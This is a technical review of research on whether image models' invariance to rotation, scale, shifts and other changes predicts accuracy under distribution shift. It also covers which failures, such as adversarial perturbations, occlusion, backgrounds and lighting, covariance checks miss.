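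For a classifier that is exactly invariant to these rotations, D is zero and p_t equals p, so EI equals its average confidence. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that networks designed for rotation invariance may not follow their trend. Their result therefore applies mainly to ordinary networks and gives little guidance about those built to be covariant.

They also tested average confidence and label agreement separately. On the ordinary validation images, each was clearly related to accuracy. On the shifted sets, confidence alone did not correlate highly with accuracy, and agreement alone did less well than EI. EI's correlation with accuracy apparently depends on combining the two.

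Yet confidence alone can predict accuracy quite well. Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking*, computed the average probability that each of 173 ImageNet models and 89 vision-language models gave to its chosen label on ImageNet-R. This average, which requires no transformed images, had a rank correlation of 0.829 with accuracy. The study used a different collection of models, so the gap between 0.829 and the 0.875 obtained with rotations does not show how much the rotations add.

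Confidence fails when a model confidently gives too many images the same label. A classifier that labels everything "dog" with probability 1 has a perfect EI of 1. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, therefore also measure how widely predictions are spread across the classes. They arrange the probabilities in a matrix P, with one row for each of n images and one column for each of k classes, and compute

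‖P‖_* / √(min(n, k) · n).

Here ‖P‖_* is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. With two images and two classes, the score is 1 if the model confidently assigns the images to different classes, 0.71 if it confidently assigns both to the same class, and 0.5 if it gives every class a probability of one half. With 1,000 classes and many images, a classifier that always answers "dog" scores about 0.03.

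Measures that combined confidence and spread generally predicted accuracy better than measures of either alone. The nuclear norm was the most reliable of the 12 tested, though it can fail when some classes really are much more common than others. None of the 12 measures compares an image with a transformed copy, so the results don't show whether adding EI would improve the predictions. They are still evidence that anyone who recommends a consistency check for ranking models should compare it with these measures, which take less computation.

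### What consistency adds to ordinary accuracy

A developer usually knows a model's accuracy on ordinary test images already. Since that often predicts accuracy on shifted images, as *Accuracy on the Line* reports, a consistency measure is useful only if it adds information. The partial correlation measures this:

(r_ES − r_EO r_SO) / √((1 − r_EO²)(1 − r_SO²)).

Suppose effective invariance (EI) has a correlation of 0.93 with accuracy on shifted images. If ordinary accuracy has a correlation of 0.95 with each of them, the partial correlation between EI and accuracy on shifted images, after adjusting for ordinary accuracy, is 0.28. If those two correlations are 0.80 instead, the partial correlation is 0.81. A correlation above 0.9 could therefore mean that EI adds little to what ordinary accuracy already predicts, or that it adds a great deal. Deng and colleagues don't adjust for ordinary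 accuracy. Gruver and colleagues don't either, because ordinary accuracy is what they are trying to predict.

Tu and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet's validation images was a relatively poor guide to accuracy on ImageNet-R, which leaves some room for a better predictor. Vision-language models followed different trends from classifiers trained only on labelled photographs, and sometimes from each other. A measure that needs no labels could help compare such models, but confidence might be as useful as consistency.

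The correlation between EI and accuracy seems to have little to do with geometry. When Deng and colleagues removed the colour from images instead of rotating them, the correlation was 0.900 on the validation images, 0.868 on one version of ImageNetV2 and 0.940 on ImageNet-R. If EI predicts accuracy almost as well with colour removal as with rotation, it probably reflects how securely a model recognises objects in general.

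How a model acquired its invariance also matters. Deng and colleagues compared 14 ResNet-50 networks trained with various kinds of augmentation and three trained on more data. Both groups followed the general trend on the validation images and ImageNet-R, but on ImageNet-A only the augmented networks departed from it. The comparison is small, but it suggests that training for consistency may make consistency a weaker sign of accuracy.

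EI can also estimate how one model's accuracy varies between datasets. Deng and colleagues compared accuracy and EI for each of six classifiers across the test sets of ImageNet-C, which contain distortions such as noise and blur. The correlations were above 0.90 whether EI was measured with rotation or grayscale. Stronger distortion lowers both a classifier's accuracy and its confidence, which would produce much of this correlation. A developer would still need some labelled datasets to fit the line that converts EI into estimated accuracy.

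Each of these scores comes from the same dataset as the accuracy it tracks. A factory that wants to know how its classifier will perform with new cameras can compute EI once it has images from them, even unlabelled ones. The correlations don't show that EI on images from the old cameras would have predicted accuracy on images from the new ones.

Deng and colleagues collected some of the data needed to compare rotation consistency directly with corruption benchmarks. They tested the same models on blurred photographs and several natural shifts, and measured rotation consistency for all of them. They did not ask whether consistency or accuracy on blurred images better predicts accuracy on a natural shift. A fair comparison would measure both on ordinary photographs and their distorted copies, adjust for accuracy on the ordinary photographs, and test the predictions on a new dataset. Taori and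 colleagues made such an adjustment for corruptions and found a correlation of 0.24, which could serve as a baseline, although it applies only to ImageNetV2.

### Learned invariance depends on the data

Consistency measured on one set of images may also not carry over to another. In Gruver and colleagues' tests, local equivariance error (LEE) rose from training to test images, and rose again on medical images of tissue and retinas. The rise was similar for convolutional networks and transformers, so convolution did not prevent the loss of covariance.

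Experiments with small networks suggest why this happens. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) describes fully connected networks, which have no built-in covariance, trained on either handwritten digits or pictures of clothing, including versions rotated by multiples of 90 degrees. The outputs varied little when new images of the kind used in training were rotated. They varied much more on the other dataset, and the amount of variation differed more between random seeds. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) adds that how much invariance was lost depended on which dataset the network had learned from. It suggests that networks can apply learned invariance to images that fall between training examples but have difficulty extending it beyond them, which would favour networks trained on the more varied clothing images.

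Moskalev and colleagues used wrap-around shifts, as well as the rotations of digits described earlier, to compare built-in invariance, augmentation alone and augmentation with a penalty. In the network with built-in invariance, the first layer shares its weights across the transformations and pools the results. Besides the covariance error, the researchers compared saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influenced a decision. They rotated or shifted the maps back into alignment and computed their similarity, where 1 means the network used the same parts of the digit each time.

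| Transformation | Source of invariance | Accuracy | Covariance error | Saliency similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter turns | Built in | 94.6% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Quarter turns | Augmentation only | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Quarter turns | Augmentation and penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Wrap-around shifts | Built in | 96.6% | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Wrap-around shifts | Augmentation only | 96.2% | 50.8 | 0.57 |
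| Wrap-around shifts | Augmentation and penalty | 93.1% | 0.01 | 0.95 |

The low saliency similarity suggests that the networks trained with augmentation alone learned separate features for each orientation of a digit. These features are enough to classify familiar digits in every orientation, but nothing in the design makes them consistent on an unfamiliar image. The high saliency similarity of the penalised networks is less informative, because the researchers adjusted the penalty until the similarity was at least 0.95.

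They then tested the networks on a gradual transition from digits to clothing:

D(β) = (1 − β) × digits + β × clothing,

with β increasing from 0. The invariance learned through augmentation deteriorated quickly, even for small β. The built-in and penalised networks kept a low covariance error. The built-in networks also kept more of their original accuracy than those with augmentation alone. The penalised networks did so for shifts but not for quarter turns, so even invariance that survives a distribution shift doesn't guarantee that accuracy will. Moskalev and colleagues suggest that the lower starting accuracy of the penalised networks may explain this. Their networks had five fully connected layers and about 230,000 parameters, and the transition from digits to clothing resembles no change a deployed camera would meet. The experiment shows that learned invariance can fail in this way,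 but not how often it does so in large modern models.

Kvinge and colleagues reached a milder conclusion with convolutional networks. They compared ordinary networks trained on rotated digits with networks designed for covariance under 45-degree rotations. On several unfamiliar datasets, the ordinary networks' features were nearly as invariant as those of the designed networks, and much more invariant than those of untrained networks. Moskalev and colleagues did not use convolutional networks, and they measured unscaled differences at the output, whereas Kvinge and colleagues divided each error by the typical distance between the features of different images. Either difference could explain the disagreement. Kvinge and colleagues still consider a covariant design safer when invariance is critical and unfamiliar data are likely.

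### Invariance through insensitivity

Kvinge and colleagues found a different order at the output. The untrained networks' class probabilities were by far the most invariant to rotation, followed by those of the specially designed networks and then those of the networks trained with augmentation. A tester who chose between the three by output consistency alone would therefore choose an untrained network. The likely reason for this invariance is that an untrained network barely responds to its input, as in Schlesinger and colleagues' test of LEE.

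Moskalev and colleagues explain how their penalty causes a similar insensitivity by analysing a network with a single linear layer, h(x) = Wx. Let G be a rotation and let ε = x − Gx be the difference between an image and its rotated copy. The penalty is ½‖Wε‖². Reducing it by gradient descent in very small steps gives

dW/dt = −W εεᵀ,

so that W(t)ε = exp(−‖ε‖² t) W(0)ε.

The response to the pattern ε fades away, while the response to any pattern perpendicular to ε stays the same. With many training images, there are many patterns like ε, and some of them also help distinguish a 3 from an 8.

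A linear network that ignores quarter turns loses three quarters of its independent inputs. The turns move each pixel through four positions, and the network must give all four the same weight. A 36 × 36 pixel image, the size used in the experiment, therefore provides only 324 independent numbers instead of 1,296. A non-linear network can avoid most of this loss by testing for a pattern in each orientation before combining the results, as networks with built-in invariance do.

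The theorem shows only that a linear network's greatest sensitivity cannot increase. The sensitivity measurements on the five-layer networks are broader evidence, since both sensitivity and accuracy fell with all three forms of the penalty that Moskalev and colleagues tried. A tester can check for the same problem by measuring how much a model responds to changes that should matter, such as replacing one object with another. If those responses have shrunk along with the covariance error, the lower error may be worthless as a sign of improvement.

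### Vision-language models and rotated images

Qiu and colleagues found that recent vision-language models recognise rotated photographs much better than rotated drawings or characters. They showed each model two images and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. In half the pairs it could, and in the rest the second image showed something else. The characters came from 50 handwritten scripts, many of them rare.

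| Model | Rotated photographs recognised | Rotated sketches recognised | Rotated characters recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.0% | 84.8% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.3% | 73.2% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 55.3% | 14.5% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 29.2% | 5.7% | 13.5% |

The models seldom mistook different objects for rotated copies, though GPT-5.2 did so for 19% of pairs of different characters. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may do better.

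The scores for photographs and sketches can be compared directly because both sets show the same seven kinds of object, such as dogs and guitars, at rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The characters were rotated by 10 to 90 degrees, so their scores are not directly comparable with the others.

Qiu and colleagues attribute the differences to familiarity and argue that the models recognise the object instead of comparing shapes. Their results for changes of size support this, since all the models were at least 95% accurate on English letters but only 74% to 83% on the 50 scripts. However, familiarity with a script is not enough to explain their results for rotation. GPT-5.2 recognised 70% of the rotated characters from the 50 scripts, but only 53% of rotated letters in Times New Roman and 39% of rotated handwritten English letters. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did worse on rotated handwritten English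 than on the 50 scripts.

The experiment tests whether the models can answer questions about a pair of images, not whether their responses are covariant. A model could label a dog correctly at every angle and still answer the question about rotation wrongly. When Qiu and colleagues asked the models to name the main object, accuracy was between 94.5% and 100% for every type of image. But each model saw the original and the rotated copy together, so it could have named the object from the upright image alone. A direct test of invariance would show each image separately and count how often the answer changed.

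The wording and context of the question also affect the result. Two worked examples raised the share of rotated Malayalam characters that GPT-5.2 recognised from 34% to 85%, while its accuracy on pairs of different characters fell only from 94% to 91%. The same examples lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's recognition rate from 38% to 34%. At least for GPT-5.2, much of the original failure evidently came from how the model interpreted or approached the task.

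Qiu and colleagues also tested the image encoders, which turn a picture into features, by measuring the cosine similarity between the features of a character and its rotated copy. Similarity fell as the angle grew, most steeply for DINOv2, but stayed relatively high for the encoder of a smaller Qwen model. They conclude that this encoder retains the invariance and that the language part of the model loses it. High cosine similarity is weak evidence for this because, as Bruintjes and colleagues point out, it also rises when all features share a large average value. The features of two different characters might then be almost as similar as those of a character and its rotated copy. Comparing the two kinds of pair would show whether the encoder can distinguish a rotated copy from a different character.

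## Which failures does a covariance check miss?

A covariance check tests how a model responds to a particular transformation, so it can miss failures caused by other changes to the image. A classifier could pass every check on size, affine warps and relative motion but still mistake a dog in fog for a sheep. Passing the size check would imply only that the classifier makes the same mistake when someone enlarges the foggy picture.

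Covariance checks don't test most of the ways an image can change. A CIFAR-10 colour image has 32 × 32 pixels, stored as 3,072 numbers. An affine warp, including shifts, has six parameters, so small warps can change the image in at most six independent directions out of 3,072. On average, only 0.2% of the squared size of random pixel noise lies in those six directions.

### Noise, blur and compression

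Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, tested partly covariant networks on CIFAR-10-C, here with 19 types of corruption. They split the first layer of a small convolutional network into parallel branches. One version had an ordinary branch and a branch covariant under quarter turns. Another also had a branch designed for covariance under rescaling. The accuracies below are for corrupted images with a further small perturbation, of strength 0.01, added on top:

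| Corruption | Ordinary network | With rotation branch | With rotation and scale branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 5.38% | 14.68% | 1.84% |
| Motion blur | 6.34% | 10.46% | 1.82% |
| JPEG compression | 8.68% | 17.44% | 4.35% |
| Fog | 3.64% | 6.97% | 1.39% |
| Average of all 19 | 7.28% | 13.59% | 2.95% |

The network with only a rotation branch did better than the ordinary network on all 19 corruptions, but the network with both branches did worse on all 19. Two other versions, which combined the layers differently, also had lower averages than the ordinary network (2.76% and 3.01%). Adding covariant layers can therefore help or hurt, depending on the transformation and how the designer combines the layers.

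These figures reflect the effect of an added perturbation as well as noise or blur. The ordinary network's average is below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, so the perturbation must have exploited the networks' weaknesses. The network with both branches had resisted such perturbations best on uncorrupted images, and Wang, Uddin and colleagues don't explain the reversal on corrupted ones. Only the first layer contained covariant branches, so the networks as a whole might not have passed a covariance check. The scale-channel networks come closer to passing one, but their tests on STL-10 left out most of the blurred photographs.

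Lindeberg replies that wide filters suppress noise, because they average over many pixels. The Laplacian of a bright blob, used as an example earlier, shows how far this helps. If every pixel has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in the scale-normalised response has a standard deviation of about

σ / √(2πs),

where s is the filter's variance. With σ = 0.5, that is 0.20 for a narrow filter with s = 1 and 0.05 for a wide one with s = 16. The largest noise response in a picture of 100 × 100 pixels is typically three to four times the standard deviation, so about 0.6 to 0.8 for the narrow filter and 0.15 to 0.2 for the wide one. A blob that matches the wide filter gives a response of 0.5 and stands out clearly there. But a system that keeps the largest response over all filter sizes would choose the noise in the narrow filter. Wide filters help only if the system has some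 way of ignoring the narrow ones, and they can't recover an object whose details are as small as the noise.

### Cropping, borders and interpolation

A model can also pass a check on an idealised transformation but fail on the version a camera produces. For example, AFC, a network guaranteed to be invariant to cyclic shifts, still gave unstable results under realistic one-pixel shifts.

Michaeli, Maron and Soudry (2026), in *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation*, found the same limit in a vision transformer. They started with AF-XCiT, which is designed to be invariant to cyclic shifts, including shifts by fractions of a pixel. They also trained two versions with position codes, which break the invariance. One kept the codes permanently, and the other lost them gradually during training.

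| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy after random cyclic shifts |
|---|---|---|
| XCiT (ordinary transformer) | 70.5% | 68.8% |
| AF-XCiT | 70.6% | 70.6% |
| AF-XCiT, position codes kept | 71.4% | 70.3% |
| AF-XCiT, position codes removed during training | 71.1% | 71.1% |

Michaeli and colleagues searched for the most harmful shift of each image. With cyclic shifts, the network version that kept its position codes lost much more accuracy than the invariant versions. The gap was much smaller with shifts that cropped the picture or interpolated between pixels. They conclude that strict invariance to cyclic shifts doesn't guarantee robustness to borders, cropping or interpolation. Keeping the position codes also gave the highest accuracy on unshifted photographs, although the differences are small and come from two training runs per network. Real photographs don't wrap around, so exact cyclic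 invariance may discard some useful information.

Rotation has a similar problem. *GMR-Conv* (2025) compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with one designed for covariance under rotations and reflections. The covariant network's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 73.45% on the original photographs to 42.39% on rotated ones. The ordinary network's accuracy fell further, from 74.20% to 28.41%. But by the accuracy bound, rotation must still have changed the covariant network's label on at least 31% of the photographs. Reflection, which needs no interpolation and leaves no gaps, lowered its accuracy by only three points.

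In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10, angles such as 45 degrees were the hardest for most networks. Turning a square picture by 45 degrees leaves about 17% of the frame without original content, whereas a quarter turn leaves no gaps. Software also has to interpolate nearly every pixel at 45 degrees. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) likewise cites boundary effects as the reason invariance error did not reach zero under rotation.

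A defender of covariance checks can answer that these failures come from testing the wrong transformation. A tester can cut two overlapping frames out of a larger photograph, as a moving camera would, and count how often the label changes. Some tests deliberately avoid this. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026), Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues tile copies of a photograph into a mosaic, shift the mosaic and cut out the centre. This prevents black borders and isolates the network's response to position, but it is equivalent to a cyclic shift. A good score on such a test therefore doesn't rule out failures at the border.

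### Adversarial changes

In an adversarial attack, someone who knows the model looks for a small change to the image that produces a wrong label. Covariance can make such attacks easier. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) shows why with two pictures, one of a white dot (pixel value 1) and one of a black dot (−1), both on grey (0).

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Without any requirement of invariance, it can put all its weight on the pixel where the dot lies. An attacker must then change that pixel by 1, which turns the dot grey. If the classifier must recognise the dot wherever it lies, it has to weight all d pixels equally, so it can use only the sum of the pixels. That sum is 1 for the white dot and −1 for the black one. An attacker can cancel it by changing every pixel by 1/d, and the overall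 size of this change is

√(d × 1/d²) = 1/√d.

For a picture of 28 × 28 pixels, the attacker has to change each pixel by only 0.0013, which is too little to see. Singla and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in one kind of infinitely wide convolutional network, and they also observe it in real networks trained on the two dots.

They also varied shift invariance within one design, a network for handwritten digits with a single convolutional layer, by changing the padding around the image. Depending on the padding, two shifted copies of an image received the same label between 18% and 98% of the time, and the more consistent versions were easier to attack. On ImageNet, AlexNet was the least consistent of the convolutional networks they compared and the hardest to attack, but it differs from newer networks in many other ways. The padding experiment is better evidence because it changed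 little else.

Shift invariance doesn't always make a network easier to fool. When Singla and colleagues built artificial classes from random patterns, an attacker needed an average change of 0.113 to fool a fully connected network and only 0.033 to fool a shift-invariant one. With classes made of waves, the fully connected network was easier to fool, at 0.129 compared with 0.272. Shifting a random pattern produces many different patterns, which the shift-invariant network must separate from those of the other class. A shifted wave is still a combination of the same sine and cosine, so invariance makes the task no harder.

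Resistance to warps can also conflict with resistance to pixel noise. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves this for an artificial task in which one pixel is highly informative and the others are less so. A classifier that relies on the informative pixel withstands small noise, but an attacker can defeat it by moving that pixel with a slight shift or rotation. Ignoring every position the pixel could move to protects the classifier from this attack, but it must then rely on the less informative pixels, which noise can overwhelm.

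Covariance helped in other experiments. *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo, 2018) reports that networks covariant under rotation were much less vulnerable to geometric attacks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. According to a survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2018), the improvement was large for small shifts and rotations but marginal for local distortions of shape. So the networks gained most against attacks close to the transformation they were designed for.

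Wang, Uddin and colleagues found that covariance also protected a network against pixel attacks. These attacks include FGSM, which changes the image in one step, in the direction that most increases the model's error, and PGD, which takes many such steps. The researchers trained a ten-layer network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, with every convolutional layer covariant under quarter turns. For comparison, they trained a standard network on attacked images, which is the usual defence.

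| Strength of attack | Attack | Covariant network | Standard network trained on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | FGSM | 67.1% | 66.1% |
| 0.03 | PGD | 52.4% | 54.0% |
| 0.05 | FGSM | 60.2% | 57.3% |
| 0.05 | PGD | 37.8% | 42.1% |

The covariant network did nearly as well without seeing any attacks in training. However, both attacks use the network's gradients, which describe how its error responds to each pixel. A network can resist them merely because its gradients are a poor guide to harmful changes, so confirming the result would take an attack that doesn't use gradients. The paper's theory doesn't establish general protection either, since its proof allows a covariant network's gradients to vary freely when an image changes in ways the symmetry doesn't cover.

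Given these results, a tester can't infer resistance to attacks from a covariance score. Singla and colleagues also cite Kamath and colleagues, who found that training for more rotation invariance lowered adversarial robustness, even in networks designed for covariance under rotation.

A model can also respond too little to changes in what an image shows. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that they could alter the class-specific content of almost any image from ImageNet or a set of handwritten digits without changing a network's hidden activations. If the network's response stays the same while a 3 becomes an 8, the label must be wrong for at least one of them. Checks on size and viewpoint can't detect this, just as they can't detect a classifier that gives every image the same label. Jacobsen (2019) found in *Exploiting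 Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that networks trained to resist small pixel changes were more vulnerable to these content changes than undefended networks.

### Occlusion, new surfaces and deformation

Some changes in a scene hide or reveal things, so no warp of the image taken before the change can produce the image taken after it. If a camera moves ten centimetres sideways while viewing a dog ten metres away through a fence two metres away, the fence moves five times as far across the image as the dog does. A filter that covers parts of both receives two different shifts at once, and the fence now hides different parts of the dog.

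The closest measured case uses three-dimensional point clouds instead of photographs. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) tests ten network designs on objects with 15 types of corruption, training each design with and without a penalty that encourages invariance to certain perturbations. The penalty raised accuracy by 10.5 percentage points on average under occlusion and by 13.4 points under a simulated laser scan. Both corruptions remove parts of an object's surface, as did one of the training perturbations. The penalty lowered accuracy by 1.3 points under rotation and had little effect under most other corruptions.

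The improvement under occlusion therefore came from training on missing surfaces. RIConv++, a network designed to be invariant to rotation, had the best overall corruption score, but its error was only 5% lower than an ordinary reference network's. Rotation invariance alone does not determine how a network treats an object with its back missing, because that object is not a rotated version of the whole one.

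Turning an object also brings new surfaces into view. A box with a square base, seen from far away, shows only its front when it faces the camera. After a 30-degree turn, a previously hidden side takes up 37% of the box's visible width. The affine rule describes how the front should narrow, but the first image contains no information about the side. This helps explain why the linear rules fitted to DINOv2's features did so poorly on such turns.

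Lindeberg doesn't claim that his theory covers these cases, but he suggests extending it to occlusion by adding learning and a mechanism that stops the smoothing at an object's boundary. The system would have to find the boundary first. He also points out that filters tuned to different velocities can respond separately to two transparent layers that move differently, such as a reflection in a window and the street behind it. That may help separate the layers, but it can't restore what an opaque object hides.

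A check that warps the whole photograph in one way also doesn't test how a model handles deformable objects. When a cat curls up, each small patch of fur may undergo roughly an affine warp, but neighbouring patches undergo different ones. The survey's summary of Dumont and colleagues' results supports this concern, because covariance under rotation gave little protection against local distortions. However, those distortions were adversarial and much smaller than a change of posture.

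### Backgrounds and unfamiliar objects

A model can pass a covariance check while relying on the background. If it recognises boats by the water around them, as some models may do on LAION-C, doubling the picture's size enlarges both the boat and the water, so the label stays the same. If 95% of the boats in the test set are on water, the model labels 95% of them correctly at both sizes, and a check on size or viewpoint doesn't reveal its errors on the other 5%.

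Covariance checks expose shortcuts that rely on information the tested transformation changes. Michaeli and colleagues compared two versions of Rapidash, a network that classifies three-dimensional objects. One version was strictly covariant and was 83.7% accurate. The other also received information about each object's orientation in the dataset's own coordinates, where most objects stand upright, and was 88.0% accurate. When the researchers rotated the objects by random angles without giving the network those angles, the accuracy of the version with orientation information fell to 14.8%, while that of the covariant version stayed at 83.6%. A resizing check would not expose a network that recognises boats by the water around them, because a resized boat is still on water.

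The check also can't cover new kinds of object. A classifier with a fixed list of classes has to give one of its labels to an animal that isn't on the list, and an exactly invariant classifier will give it the same wrong label at every size. Learned invariance may not even hold for the new object, just as vision-language models performed worse on resized characters from rare scripts than on resized English letters.

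### Lighting and other additions

Defenders of covariance can add a transformation to the list whenever they can state a rule for it. Lindeberg does this for lighting. The brightness I that reaches a camera is roughly the share of light a surface reflects, ρ, multiplied by the light that falls on it, i. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

log I = log ρ + log i.

If the brightness of the light is multiplied by C, the logarithm of image intensity, log I, increases by log C at every point. This doesn't change the response of filters that measure differences in log I. *Invariance of visual operations at the level of receptive fields* (2012) derives this result, which also covers changes in a camera's exposure.

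For example, if the two sides of an edge have brightnesses of 100 and 50 and a cloud halves the light, they become 50 and 25. The difference between them falls from 50 to 25, but the difference between their natural logarithms stays at 0.69. This holds for every surface pattern and requires no training.

Lindeberg notes that the invariance is exact only if brightness is multiplied by the same factor, C, over the whole receptive field, which isn't the case at the edge of a shadow. A shadow that halves the light on a plain wall changes the natural logarithm of brightness by 0.69. A boundary between two paints, one of which reflects twice as much light as the other, produces the same difference, so the filter alone can't distinguish them. *Normative theory of visual receptive fields* (2017) therefore limits the claim to changes that multiply the brightness locally.

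A vision system can compensate for uniform changes in lighting by comparing the logarithms of brightnesses, because multiplying two brightnesses by the same factor doesn't change the difference between their logarithms. Fog does change this difference, because it adds scattered light as well as weakening the light from the object. If fog halves brightnesses of 100 and 50 and then adds 100 to each, they become 150 and 125, and the difference between their natural logarithms drops from 0.69 to 0.18. Logarithms also amplify noise in dark regions. An error of two units changes the logarithm by about 0.02 at a brightness of 100, but by 0.4 at a brightness of 4. A system that uses logarithms to handle lighting may therefore become more sensitive to noise, which covariance doesn't cover.

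Gaussian blur also follows a rule within Lindeberg's family of filters. Blurring an image with variance b and then filtering it with variance s gives the same smoothed values as filtering the original with variance s + b. A tester could use this rule to check the early layers, but it doesn't make recognition invariant to blur. Blurring the earlier blob, which has variance 4, by another 4 halves its largest normalised response from 0.5 to 0.25, and the blur leaves no sharp detail for narrower filters to measure.

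For occlusion and backgrounds, a tester can usually state a rule only for the final label. Covering a small part of a dog with a grey square, or placing the dog in front of another background, shouldn't change the label "dog". The tester can count how often the label changes, and the accuracy bound applies to this disagreement rate. But no formula generates all backgrounds or obstructions the way one number generates all changes of size. The tester has to choose examples, so the disagreement rate depends on which ones they choose, much as a corruption benchmark's score depends on its list of distortions.
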